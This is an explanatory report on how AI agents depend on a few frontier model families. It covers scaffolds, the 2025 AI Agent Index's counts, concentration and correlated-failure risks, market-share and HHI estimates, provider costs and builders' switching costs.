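# The dependence of AI agents on a few frontier model families, and the risks of that concentration

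## What does it mean for an AI agent to depend on a model?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human input. A person might tell one to clear a backlog of support tickets, or to find and book a flight, and come back later to see the result. Most AI agents on sale run on another company's model, which the seller pays to use. Outside China, that company is usually OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025, and found that almost all of them relied on models from those three companies.

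The model an agent depends on is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can support many different products. A model family is the set of successive and differently sized models that one developer releases under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, or Google's Gemini. A model provider is a company that trains a foundation model and sells access to it. An agent builder is a company that makes the agent product, often using a model it does not own. A company can be both, as OpenAI is.

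The builder of an agent mostly adds the scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A tool is any function that the scaffold can run when the model's output calls for it, such as searching a database or sending an email. The scaffold usually sends requests to the model through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers. The main alternative is an open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run it themselves. An agent can have an open scaffold and still use a closed model. Staufer and colleagues counted seven agents whose developers had published the scaffold's code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, both of which normally call closed models.

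Researchers have never agreed on what separates an agent from a chatbot. The Index required an agent to have some autonomy, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings, and be general enough to handle vague instructions. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls reliably without step-by-step guidance and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. A chatbot that only searches the web and summarises what it finds would not qualify.

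### One task, step by step

Suppose a sales worker types an instruction into an agent: Maria Lopez has changed jobs, so update her customer record with the new employer.

The scaffold puts together a message containing the builder's standing instructions, the worker's request and a description of each available tool, such as one that searches contacts and one that edits them. It sends this message over the API to the computers where the model runs. The model has no direct access to the customer database. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It sends a structured request back to the scaffold as text, in effect "search contacts for Maria Lopez".

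The scaffold runs the search and finds two people with that name. It then sends the model the original request, the tool descriptions, the model's own tool call and the search result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this procedure for developers. This time the model outputs a request to edit one of the two records. The scaffold can make the edit immediately or wait for the worker's approval. After the edit, the scaffold sends the model the result in a third message, and the model writes the sentence that the worker reads.

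So a one-line correction took three calls to the provider. The model, on the provider's side, chose between the two Marias, and the scaffold, on the builder's side, changed the record. The builder also decides what the model's requests can reach. In the agent tools that HubSpot documents for developers, for instance, an agent gets no customer data unless someone has given it a tool for fetching that data. Some tools, though, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's own servers, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, and a builder that uses those rents part of its toolset along with the model.

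A chatbot running on the same model could only have told the worker how to fix the record, which is the main reason dependence matters more for agents. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm through a person who acts on their output, while agents can do it directly. If a chatbot names the wrong Maria, the worker has a chance to notice before changing anything, whereas an agent may have overwritten her record before the worker sees the mistake.

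The length of a task also matters, because errors accumulate over its steps. Suppose a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the whole task. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent. If the provider's next version is right only 98 percent of the time per step, that chance drops to about 36 percent. Someone asking a chatbot single questions would hardly notice the difference. This calculation exaggerates the effect, since real steps are not independent and agents often catch and repair their own errors, but a small change in the model can still cause a large change in the agent's performance. Interruptions also do more harm to agents. A chatbot user who loses the connection can ask again later, but an agent that loses its model partway through a task may leave a record changed without having informed anyone.

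Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions makes the agent more like a chatbot, but it reduces the labour the agent saves. Many people also follow a chatbot's advice without checking it, so the difference between the two is one of degree.

### Who controls what in three products

Three products from the Index show how differently companies can divide up this chain. ChatGPT Agent is OpenAI's own product. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a web browser with a built-in agent. Breeze is a set of agents from HubSpot, which sells software for keeping customer records.

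| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | OpenAI | Index annotators were unsure | OpenAI |
| Who makes the scaffold | OpenAI | Perplexity | HubSpot, with settings from the customer |
| Where the agent acts | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | The user's browser | Mainly the customer's own data and business tools |
| When a person must approve | Before sensitive steps, such as a purchase | Annotators saw no approval step | By default, though agents that start automatically can run without it |

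OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with a new model in the same family as o3, one of its reasoning models, plus a remote browser and a terminal with limited network access, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model or agent and what it found, and this one covers the agent as a whole. Because OpenAI owns both the model and the software around it, it can fix a problem in whichever is easier to change. Staufer and colleagues note that the developers of most chat agents cannot coordinate safety in this way, because their agents depend on another company's model. OpenAI still has little control over the websites its agent visits.

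The AI Agent Index, whose annotators used public information, lists the model behind Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, as "unsure". It also places Comet at the top of a five-level scale of autonomy, on which the user directs everything at level 1 and only watches at level 5. A user can stop Comet in the middle of a task but has little opportunity to steer it. Someone who gives Comet a task may have no way of telling whose model is controlling its actions in the browser.

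Breeze adds another party, the customer, who makes agents by filling in HubSpot's templates. HubSpot's software picks the model automatically, at that time only from OpenAI's, so the working agent is a joint product of all three. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customer cannot inspect the model. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page describes the general result as a chain in which no single party clearly bears responsibility. An agent of this kind can also run at level 5, with no user present, once a customer has set it to start whenever certain data changes.

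Outside Breeze, HubSpot uses its own models as well as models from other companies. *HubSpot Debuts Agent Hub to Unify AI Agents* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that HubSpot launched a console called Agent Hub on July 23, 2026. Breeze Studio, where customers made their own agents, is now called Agent Builder. HubSpot's *Take action with ChatGPT* describes a connector that lets ChatGPT update HubSpot records itself. OpenAI thus supplies the model for some of HubSpot's agents and also sells a product that can do some of the same work.

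### What a builder takes from its provider

It helps to split the dependence into parts, because they fail in different ways and have different remedies.

An agent depends most obviously on a running service. Somebody's computers have to answer each request the scaffold sends, and they may not belong to the company that trained the model. Salesforce, a business software company, runs Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud, according to its *Supported Models* page. A builder in that position needs both Amazon's machines and Anthropic's model to work. A builder can also use a model only for as long as someone keeps running it, and Salesforce's page lists retirement dates.

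An agent also depends on its model for its behaviour, including its skills, its flaws and the requests it refuses. A builder can write careful instructions, withhold tools and filter the model's output, but the judgement inside each step comes from the model. Changing the model can therefore change an agent that nobody has edited. HubSpot's *Developer updates for January 2026* (2026) describes the company's switch of its Breeze Studio agents from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. By January 12, HubSpot had automatically moved existing agents to the new model, including those customers had set up before December. Its customer service, prospecting and data agents stayed as they were. HubSpot promised better reasoning, and most customers probably got it, but HubSpot made the decision for them and the new behaviour came from OpenAI's model.

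Builders also depend on the provider for knowledge about the model, and this dependence is the easiest to overlook. The provider knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and what it did about those failures, while a builder has only its own test results and whatever the provider chooses to share. The *Third-Party Model Card* from ServiceNow, another seller of business software, shows how limited this information can be. ServiceNow offers GPT-5.2 and other outside models "as-is", with no training or modification of its own. Its source for GPT-5.2 is OpenAI's system card, so a customer who reads ServiceNow's card gets OpenAI's account of the model secondhand.

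Open-weight models let a builder avoid some of these parts of dependence but not others. A builder that downloads one and runs it on its own machines no longer needs the developer's service, and nobody can replace the model with a new version without the builder's consent. But the builder still gets the model's flaws. It can examine the parameters, which a customer of a closed model cannot do, but it may still know little about how the developer trained them.

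### Concentration risk and correlation risk

When many builders take these things from the same few providers, two separate problems arise, and people often run them together.

Concentration risk is the risk that many systems stop or change together because they share a supplier. For example, a shop might use an agent to handle returns, and a clinic might use an agent from a different builder to book appointments. If both agents send their requests to the same model provider and its service fails, both will stop, even if neither agent has malfunctioned and the two businesses have never heard of each other.

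Correlation risk is the risk that separate systems make the same mistakes because they behave alike, even if they have no supplier in common. Suppose a company uses one agent to enter its invoices and a second agent, on a rival provider's model, to check the entries. An invoice from abroad gives the due date as 04/05, meaning 4 May. The first agent enters 5 April, the second reads the date the same way, and the check passes. Using two providers was a sensible precaution against outages, because one agent could keep running if the other's provider failed, but it protected the company much less against errors than the company thought.

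*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the dangers of large populations of agents. It also notes that software is easy to duplicate, which lets developers spread the enormous cost of training one model over millions of running copies. If those copies all run on the provider's service, their users are exposed to both the service's outages and the model's errors. If two firms instead run the same open-weight model on their own machines, an outage at one leaves the other working, but their agents will still tend to misread the same invoice.

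## How concentrated is the agent ecosystem?

The best available count of which models agents run on comes from Staufer and colleagues, whose Index describes 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. The count is now almost a year old, and it is something of a by-product, because they mainly wanted to record what developers disclose about their agents. Spending estimates and surveys of companies cover some of what it misses. These sources differ on which provider is ahead, but in all of them a handful of providers have most of the business.

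### Choosing the 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidates. To find them, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with web search, to name the most significant agents on the market. They then compared the list with other catalogues and consulted two specialists on Chinese AI. People made every final decision, but the search used the same three model families that the study found to be dominant.

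Each candidate had to pass three tests. First, it had to be an agent by the standard described earlier. Second, it had to have impact, which meant that it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, that its developer was worth $1 billion or more, or that its developer belonged to one of several industry safety and transparency schemes. Third, it had to be practical, meaning that the public could use it for general tasks without knowing how to program. GitHub Copilot failed the third test because it only writes code, while Claude Code passed because people can also use it for other work on a computer.

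Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including one for its model, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They relied on public material such as documentation, websites and demos, and ran no experiments. They sent drafts to the companies for correction, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The model field therefore records what each company had chosen to publish, and would not include a model that a company used for some requests without disclosing it.

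### How many agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini?

Staufer and colleagues concluded that almost all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that only the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models. Nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose among providers, and all nine were among the Index's 13 enterprise automation products. People using a chat or browser agent mostly had to use the model the builder had picked.

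"Almost all" is a bit of an overstatement. Of the 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index website, five are from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. Another five are from the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and the other 15 are from 14 companies including Microsoft, Salesforce and Perplexity. If the five Chinese products run only on their developers' own models, at most 25 of the 30 agents, or 83 percent, can rely on the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic model families. Ten of those 25 are the providers' own products. That leaves at most 15 agents, half the list, that depend on another company's model, and nearly all of those 15 seem to do so.

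Staufer and colleagues did not publish a total for each model family, and totals are hard to work out from the individual entries because many agents use models from several families. The AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini and open-source models for an agent that automates work across business apps. Opera's browser agent, Neon, mainly uses OpenAI's and Google's models and picks one to suit the task, according to the AI Agent Index's *Opera Neon* entry. Whether Neon should count once for each company or half for each depends on how Opera divides its requests, which the entry does not give.

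Other entries in the AI Agent Index are too vague to assign to any family. For SAP, a German maker of business software, the *Joule Agents* entry quotes only a promise of "the latest AI models". Even the entry for Google's own enterprise agent, *Gemini Enterprise*, reads "None found (but presumably Gemini)", though that guess is surely right. For Glean, whose agents work with a company's internal information, the *Glean Agents* entry cites page 12 of a white paper, which "suggests" that the product uses models from all three providers.

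Brand names can also hide which model a product uses. ServiceNow's *Large Language Model (LLM) Model Card (v2.0)* identifies the ServiceNow Large Language Model as gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that ServiceNow uses without further training. It belongs in the GPT column if the count is meant to track shared flaws, but perhaps not if it is meant to track exposure to OpenAI's outages.

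The entries also go out of date quickly. The AI Agent Index's 2024 entry for Salesforce's agents, *Agentforce Agents*, described a product built on Salesforce's own models. A year later, the Index listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the same product. Salesforce may have changed its suppliers, or only what it published about them. SAP has since become easier to classify. In 2026 it announced that Claude would be a primary reasoning capability across its AI products, according to Rework's account of the company's Sapphire conference. Both changes moved a large software company towards the three big families, but two companies are only weak evidence that the Index now understates the dependence.

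### What a list of products leaves out

Counting products gives each one the same weight, however many people use it. Claude Code counts once, even though it drew 348,625 searches in its busiest month, about 35 times the minimum for inclusion in the Index by search volume. OpenAI counts five times because it sells five qualifying products under different names. Weighting the agents by use would probably raise the share of the three big families, if only because so many people use ChatGPT, but the Index has no usage figures to confirm this.

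Requiring agents to be general-purpose excludes much of the market. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Harvey, which makes agents for lawyers, were among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. The effect of excluding such products is hard to predict. Coding agents use models heavily, so it matters a great deal which providers they rely on, and these may differ from the providers used by customer-service agents.

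The Index also includes few small companies. A start-up could qualify without a $1 billion valuation if enough people searched for its product, but the criteria favour big developers. If small companies rely more on open-weight models than big ones do, the Index overstates how much agents in general depend on the big three. It also omits agents that companies build for their own staff, because the public cannot use them.

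### Shares of spending

Spending is a more natural measure of a market than a list of products, but two investors' estimates of it differ widely. In January 2026, Wang, Kahl and Xu, three partners at the venture capital firm a16z, reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* on a survey of executives at 100 of the world's largest companies. They put OpenAI's share of those companies' spending on models at about 56 percent. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic took 40 percent of enterprise spending on models through APIs in 2025 and OpenAI 27 percent, according to Brainpool AI's *Specialised AI Statistics 2026*.

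The firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, as Wang and colleagues disclose at the start of their article, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Each investor found the company it had backed in the lead. But they measured different things, so this does not necessarily mean that either distorted its figures. The a16z survey left out AI coding start-ups, and coding accounts for much of Anthropic's recent growth, even among large companies. Menlo counted only spending through APIs. Either figure alone gives a very partial account of the market.

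A vendor picked the a16z survey's respondents from its database rather than at random, and companies already using AI heavily may be over-represented. Wang and colleagues observe that start-ups often deploy open-source models that they have trained further for their own purposes, while large enterprises have moved away from this. This suggests that the a16z survey and the Index, which both concentrate on big companies, miss some use of open-weight models.

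### Shares of companies

Several surveys ask the simpler question of whether a company uses a given provider at all. Wang and colleagues report their own results and figures from Yipit, a data company that tracks a panel of businesses. A third set comes from Enterprise Technology Research, via the *Wall Street Journal* and SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*.

| Who supplied the figures | What counts as use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
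|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 100 very large companies | Models in production | 78% | 44% |
| Yipit, about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies | Use of the API or applications | About 85% | About 55% |
| Enterprise Technology Research, about 500 respondents, March 2026 | Current use, with plans to continue | 56% | 48% |

Each row adds up to more than 100 percent because many companies use both providers. The figures are adoption rates, not market shares, although SaaStr calls them shares. A company that spends $10 million a year with OpenAI and $10,000 with Anthropic counts once for each.

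Adoption rates show that businesses are spreading their use more evenly over the three leading providers. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the Enterprise Technology Research survey shrank from 41 percentage points to eight in a year. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reports data from thousands of customers of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. OpenAI was the most widely used provider among them, at 63 percent, but use of Gemini and Claude had risen by 20 and 23 percentage points over the previous year. These figures are much weaker evidence of whether businesses are also using other providers.

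### Using three or more families

The most widely repeated evidence against concentration is that companies now use several model families. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, an opinion piece in *Fortune*, Messer (2026) reports that the share of enterprises running three or more rose from 68 to 81 percent. The same two figures appear in a January 2026 survey by a16z, which gives 68 percent as the result from less than a year earlier. So they describe 100 large companies surveyed by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, and not enterprises in general.

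The survey's definition is also looser than the chart implies. Wang and colleagues counted families "in testing or production", so a company with one working system and two small trials would qualify. Datadog's data come from systems already in production, and Knowles reports that 69 percent of companies run three or more models. That figure counts models rather than families, so a company using three sizes of GPT would be included. Datadog also sells tools for monitoring AI systems, so it benefits if those systems seem to be getting more complicated.

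Even if the 81 percent figure were perfectly accurate, it would describe companies rather than individual agents. A bank might use GPT to answer its customers, Claude to write code and Gemini to summarise documents. The bank uses three model families, but each agent relies on only one. How much protection the bank gets from using all three depends on whether it can move work between them.

Using several families also does little to reduce concentration in the market as a whole. If every company split its spending equally among GPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 percent of companies would be using three families, but three providers would still receive all the money.

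### Measuring concentration with one number

Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each company's percentage share, square it, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with a great many tiny companies scores close to zero. For an invented market in which four model providers have shares of 45, 30, 20 and 5 percent:

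45² + 30² + 20² + 5² = 2,025 + 900 + 400 + 25 = 3,350

Squaring the shares gives large providers extra weight. The largest provider here has nine times the share of the smallest but contributes 81 times as much to the total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same score, which here is almost exactly three.

The 2023 Merger Guidelines from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The invented market is far above that threshold and also exceeds the more lenient 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points. If the two smallest providers in the example merged, their contribution to the HHI would rise from 425 (20² + 5²) to 625 (25²). That 200-point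 increase would trigger the presumption, even though the new company would still be smaller than either of its rivals. A high HHI is not illegal in itself, nor is gaining a 45 percent share by selling a better model.

Published spending figures allow a rough calculation of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. Executives in the a16z survey expected OpenAI to have 53 percent of their spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those three shares alone give 3,457, and the remaining 11 percent could add at most 121 points, if a single company had all of it. Menlo's figures of 40 percent for Anthropic and 27 percent for OpenAI give 2,329 before counting any other company. The two investors disagree about which company leads, but on either set of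 figures, the market for models that large companies pay for is highly concentrated.

This result depends on defining the market as the sale of models to large companies. That definition is debatable, and the 30 products in the Index show how much it affects the result. The calculations below count products instead of sales, so they illustrate the method but do not estimate market power. They assume that the 15 agents from other builders are split evenly among the three big providers and that each Chinese developer uses its own model.

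| What the market consists of | HHI |
|---|---|
| The 30 agents, by the company that sells them | 667 |
| The 30 agents, by the company that supplies the model | 2,422 |
| Only the 15 agents from other builders, by the company that supplies the model | 3,333 |

For the same 30 products, a customer choosing an agent sees the first of these markets, with 22 sellers and no company above 17 percent, while a builder choosing a model sees something more like the third. The third score would stay the same if each of the 15 agents used all three providers equally, and 3,333 is the lowest score possible with three suppliers. The a16z forecast leaves 11 percent of spending to other companies, so its HHI could be lower. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google split the remaining 89 percent equally, the HHI would be between about 2,640 and 2,760, still well above the 1,800 threshold.

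The leader varies by market. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI leads in general chatbots and customer support, Anthropic leads in software development, and Gemini is strong in most uses but weak in coding. Builders of coding agents may therefore have fewer realistic options than the overall figures suggest. Among large companies, Microsoft leads in finished applications, with its Copilot products for office work and programming.

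Measured concentration also depends on whether market shares are based on spending or tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads or writes. Providers usually charge by the token, and Messer points to an enormous price gap between closed and open-weight models. If the provider with 5 percent of spending in the invented market sells an open-weight model at a tenth of its rivals' price, each dollar spent on it buys ten times as many tokens. It then processes about 34 percent of all tokens, more than any of the other three providers, and the HHI drops from 3,350 when measured by spending to about 2,770 when measured by tokens. Spending is the better guide to which companies can afford to train the next model, while tokens better reflect how much each model is used.

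The two measures probably differ most for Chinese open-weight models, because these tend to be cheap and anyone can host them. When a company downloads one and runs it on its own hardware, that use appears in neither the developer's revenue nor a hosting service's token counts. The large companies that a16z surveyed seem to have limited interest in doing this. More than a third of them now prefer closed models, a larger share than in 2024, citing the pace of improvement, their own lack of AI specialists and data security.

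## Why do agent builders rely on so few models?

Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Builders may keep buying from those few even when other models are much cheaper, because an agent needs a model that stays reliable over many steps and because moving a working agent to a different model takes effort. Economists have only recently begun to measure how much these factors matter.

### The cost of staying at the frontier

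A model provider spends heavily on computing for research and training, whether or not anybody uses the resulting model, and on running the finished model, which costs more as use grows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to the prospectus it filed ahead of selling shares to the public (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its revenue was $16.28 billion, so research computing took about 60 cents of each dollar and serving took about 15. A rival with the same research bill and a tenth of the revenue would have spent nearly six dollars on research computing for every dollar it earned. These returns to scale favour companies that already have the most customers.

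The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. The most expensive final run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts data from the research group Epoch AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research, including models that OpenAI never released.

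A newcomer may be able to skip many of those experiments by learning what worked for the leaders. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research computing budget on final runs. Denain and Wu checked this with two Chinese developers that had recently published their accounts. MiniMax's share was about 23 percent, compared with OpenAI's 10 percent, which fit the prediction. Z.ai's was about 12 percent, which did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. By mid-2026, a Z.ai model was about five points behind the best closed model on a composite benchmark, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. Getting close to the frontier seems to cost far less than reaching it first,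 though Z.ai's spending had probably risen by then.

A provider also needs chips and data centres to house them. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even a company with the money may struggle to find capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing three to four times a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, in July, it soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the capacity to meet demand, as Taboga describes. A builder needs a model that will answer millions of requests next year, which favours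 providers that reserved their capacity long ago.

### How the providers pay for it

Anthropic reserved its computing capacity by committing to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and chip leases bring its commitments to as much as $750 billion. It must pay much of this no matter how little customers use its models. Customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so a fall in demand or in token prices would cut Anthropic's income much faster than its costs.

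The cloud companies are borrowing too. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest of them will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year. That would be more than double last year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others.

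Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic has promised to buy computing from Amazon, so some of Amazon's investment can come back to it as sales. A builder may use two providers so that it has a backup, but the two could run into financial trouble together if they depend on the same investors and cloud companies.

None of this means that a large provider is about to fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as its own shares rose. An Epoch AI case study in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on Anthropic's computing growth. If money got tighter, builders would probably first notice higher prices or the retirement of models that cost too much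 to run.

### Why small differences in reliability matter

One reason builders pay frontier prices when much cheaper models are available is that small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, a model that got each step right 99 percent of the time finished about 61 percent of tasks. At 97 percent per step, it would finish only about 22 percent, so the more reliable model completes nearly three times as many tasks.

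The calculation is too simple because it assumes that errors are independent and that agents never recover from them. Errors often cluster in particular tasks, such as those involving one badly designed website. In the extreme case, a model that is right on 99 percent of steps might fail every step of one task in a hundred and complete the other 99 perfectly. Clustering therefore makes the average completion rate higher than calculated, but this doesn't help someone whose work always involves the badly designed website.

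Recovering from errors changes the result even more. If an agent makes errors at a rate of *e* per step, and notices and repairs a share *r* of them, its chance of finishing *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*. The table compares two hypothetical models. The better one costs $1 per task and the cheaper one $0.10, and fixing each failed task costs $5 of a worker's time. The comparison ignores the extra tokens that agents use to repair their errors.

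| | Better model, 99% per step | Cheaper model, 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished, no recovery | 61% | 22% |
| Total cost per task, no recovery | $2.97 | $4.01 |
| Tasks finished, 80% of errors repaired | 90% | 74% |
| Total cost per task, 80% of errors repaired | $1.48 | $1.40 |

If neither model can recover from its errors, the one with ten times the price costs less overall. If both repair most of their errors, the lower-priced model costs slightly less. But the two may not recover equally well. If the lower-priced model repaired only half of its errors, it would finish 47 percent of tasks and cost $2.75 per task in total. Taboga gives a reason to expect such a gap for models trained to imitate another model's output. They learn from situations the original model got into, so they may have had little practice recovering from their own mistakes. How far this applies to any particular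 low-priced model is uncertain.

Many tasks don't need this kind of reliability. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied model use through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one API. Developers used models close to the frontier for programming, but much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

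### What it costs to switch

A switching cost is the money, time and quality a builder loses by moving from one model to another. Redirecting the API requests is usually the easy part, and Demirer and colleagues note that marketplaces such as OpenRouter make it easier. Most of the switching cost comes from what the builder has fitted to the old model.

Switching models can require a builder to rewrite prompts, because standing instructions accumulate corrections for one model's habits. For example, if the old model kept merging customer records without permission, the builder may have added a line telling it to ask first. A more cautious model given the same line may ask about everything. Tool descriptions need similar adjustments, because models differ in when they call a tool and how they fill in the details. The builder may also have to set up credentials, access rights and links to other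 applications again.

A builder who switches models has to check whether the agent still works. Suppose the agent completed 90 percent of tasks on the old model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 87 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the builder needs about 1,800 test tasks on each model. Grading them by hand at five minutes per task takes about 150 hours per model. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number needed, and a computer can grade some kinds of work. But a new model may score lower on a test suite developed around the old one because it does the job differently.

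Getting security approval for a new model provider can take longer than the engineering work. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies want to know who handles their data, where it is stored and whom they can hold liable, so a builder that serves them may need their consent before sending anything to a new provider. Buying a model through a cloud platform should help if the customer has already approved that platform. Claude, for instance, is sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

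An agent's stored context can be easy or very hard to move to another model, depending on where it is kept. If the agent's notes about its users are plain text in the builder's own database, another model can read them. If they are in a provider's own memory system, the builder may have to convert them or start again. Messer sees a precedent in PL/SQL, Oracle's extension of the standard database language SQL. Companies wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL, then found that they would have to rewrite them all to leave Oracle.

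Finally, a customer that splits its work between two providers might qualify for neither one's best volume discount. Anthropic has been offering large customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year, non-cancellable contracts with a minimum spend, according to Kahn. Most of Anthropic's revenue does not yet seem to come from such contracts, though. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver, less than two months' revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* reports that many companies hesitate to sign long contracts in case a rival releases a better model.

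### Are models becoming interchangeable?

Some people in the industry think all this matters very little. Messer argues that the best open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and that providers of closed models increasingly keep customers through inertia. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the home appliance company Mill, calls the risk that companies will switch to cheaper models "existential" for the AI companies. On this view, builders use a few models because those are currently the best, and would soon switch if that changed.

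The opposite view is that agents deepen lock-in, because more of the product is fitted to the model. People who chat with AI can switch easily. The 170 active users in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used 2.8 chat services on average, and trying another one only means opening another tab. An agent with 40 tools and a year of corrections in its prompts is much harder to move to another model. Business customers also tend to stay and spend more. PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40 percent more than a year earlier. But customers might stay and spend more because they are satisfied or because switching is hard, so this figure doesn't show which view is right.

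Data on what developers use are more helpful, and at first they seem to support lock-in. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Among those that used several, most gave over 90 percent of their work to one, which suggests they were mainly trying out the others. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they consistently accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens used. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took most of their use from older versions rather than from rivals.

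However, the same study found that the most popular model usually kept its lead for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the OpenRouter marketplace at some point in 2025. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

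The four companies' share dropped even though their weekly use on OpenRouter nearly tripled over the same six months, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Total use grew almost eightfold, and most of the growth went to other models. This would make sense if developers chose cheap models for new work and kept much of their existing work on the models they already used. It also roughly fits a prediction in the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, that customers who gain little from AI will move to cheap open models while those who gain a lot stay with expensive ones.

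OpenRouter also attracts developers who want to be able to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, and that companies with carefully tested integrations probably switch models more slowly. It also found that model versions lose share within individual applications, so existing products do change models, though many may be moving to the same developer's next version.

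Price data also leave it unclear whether builders are locked in to their models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This is weaker evidence of lock-in than it appears, because better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing companies that sold the same model at different prices, and found that a 10 percent cut brought slightly more than 10 percent extra use. Their comparison is a fairer test of how buyers respond to price, but it provides little evidence about their willingness to change models, since the model stayed the same.

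A better test would follow individual agents. When a rival model became cheaper or more reliable, researchers would record how many builders switched, how many hours switching took and how much worse the agent performed afterwards. If agents with more tools and longer tasks took much longer to switch, the lock-in view would be right. None of these studies has such records. On the current evidence, builders seem to switch from one model version to another quite easily, and from one model developer to another less easily. The large companies about which least is known probably find it hardest to switch.

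## What power do model providers have over the agents built on their models?

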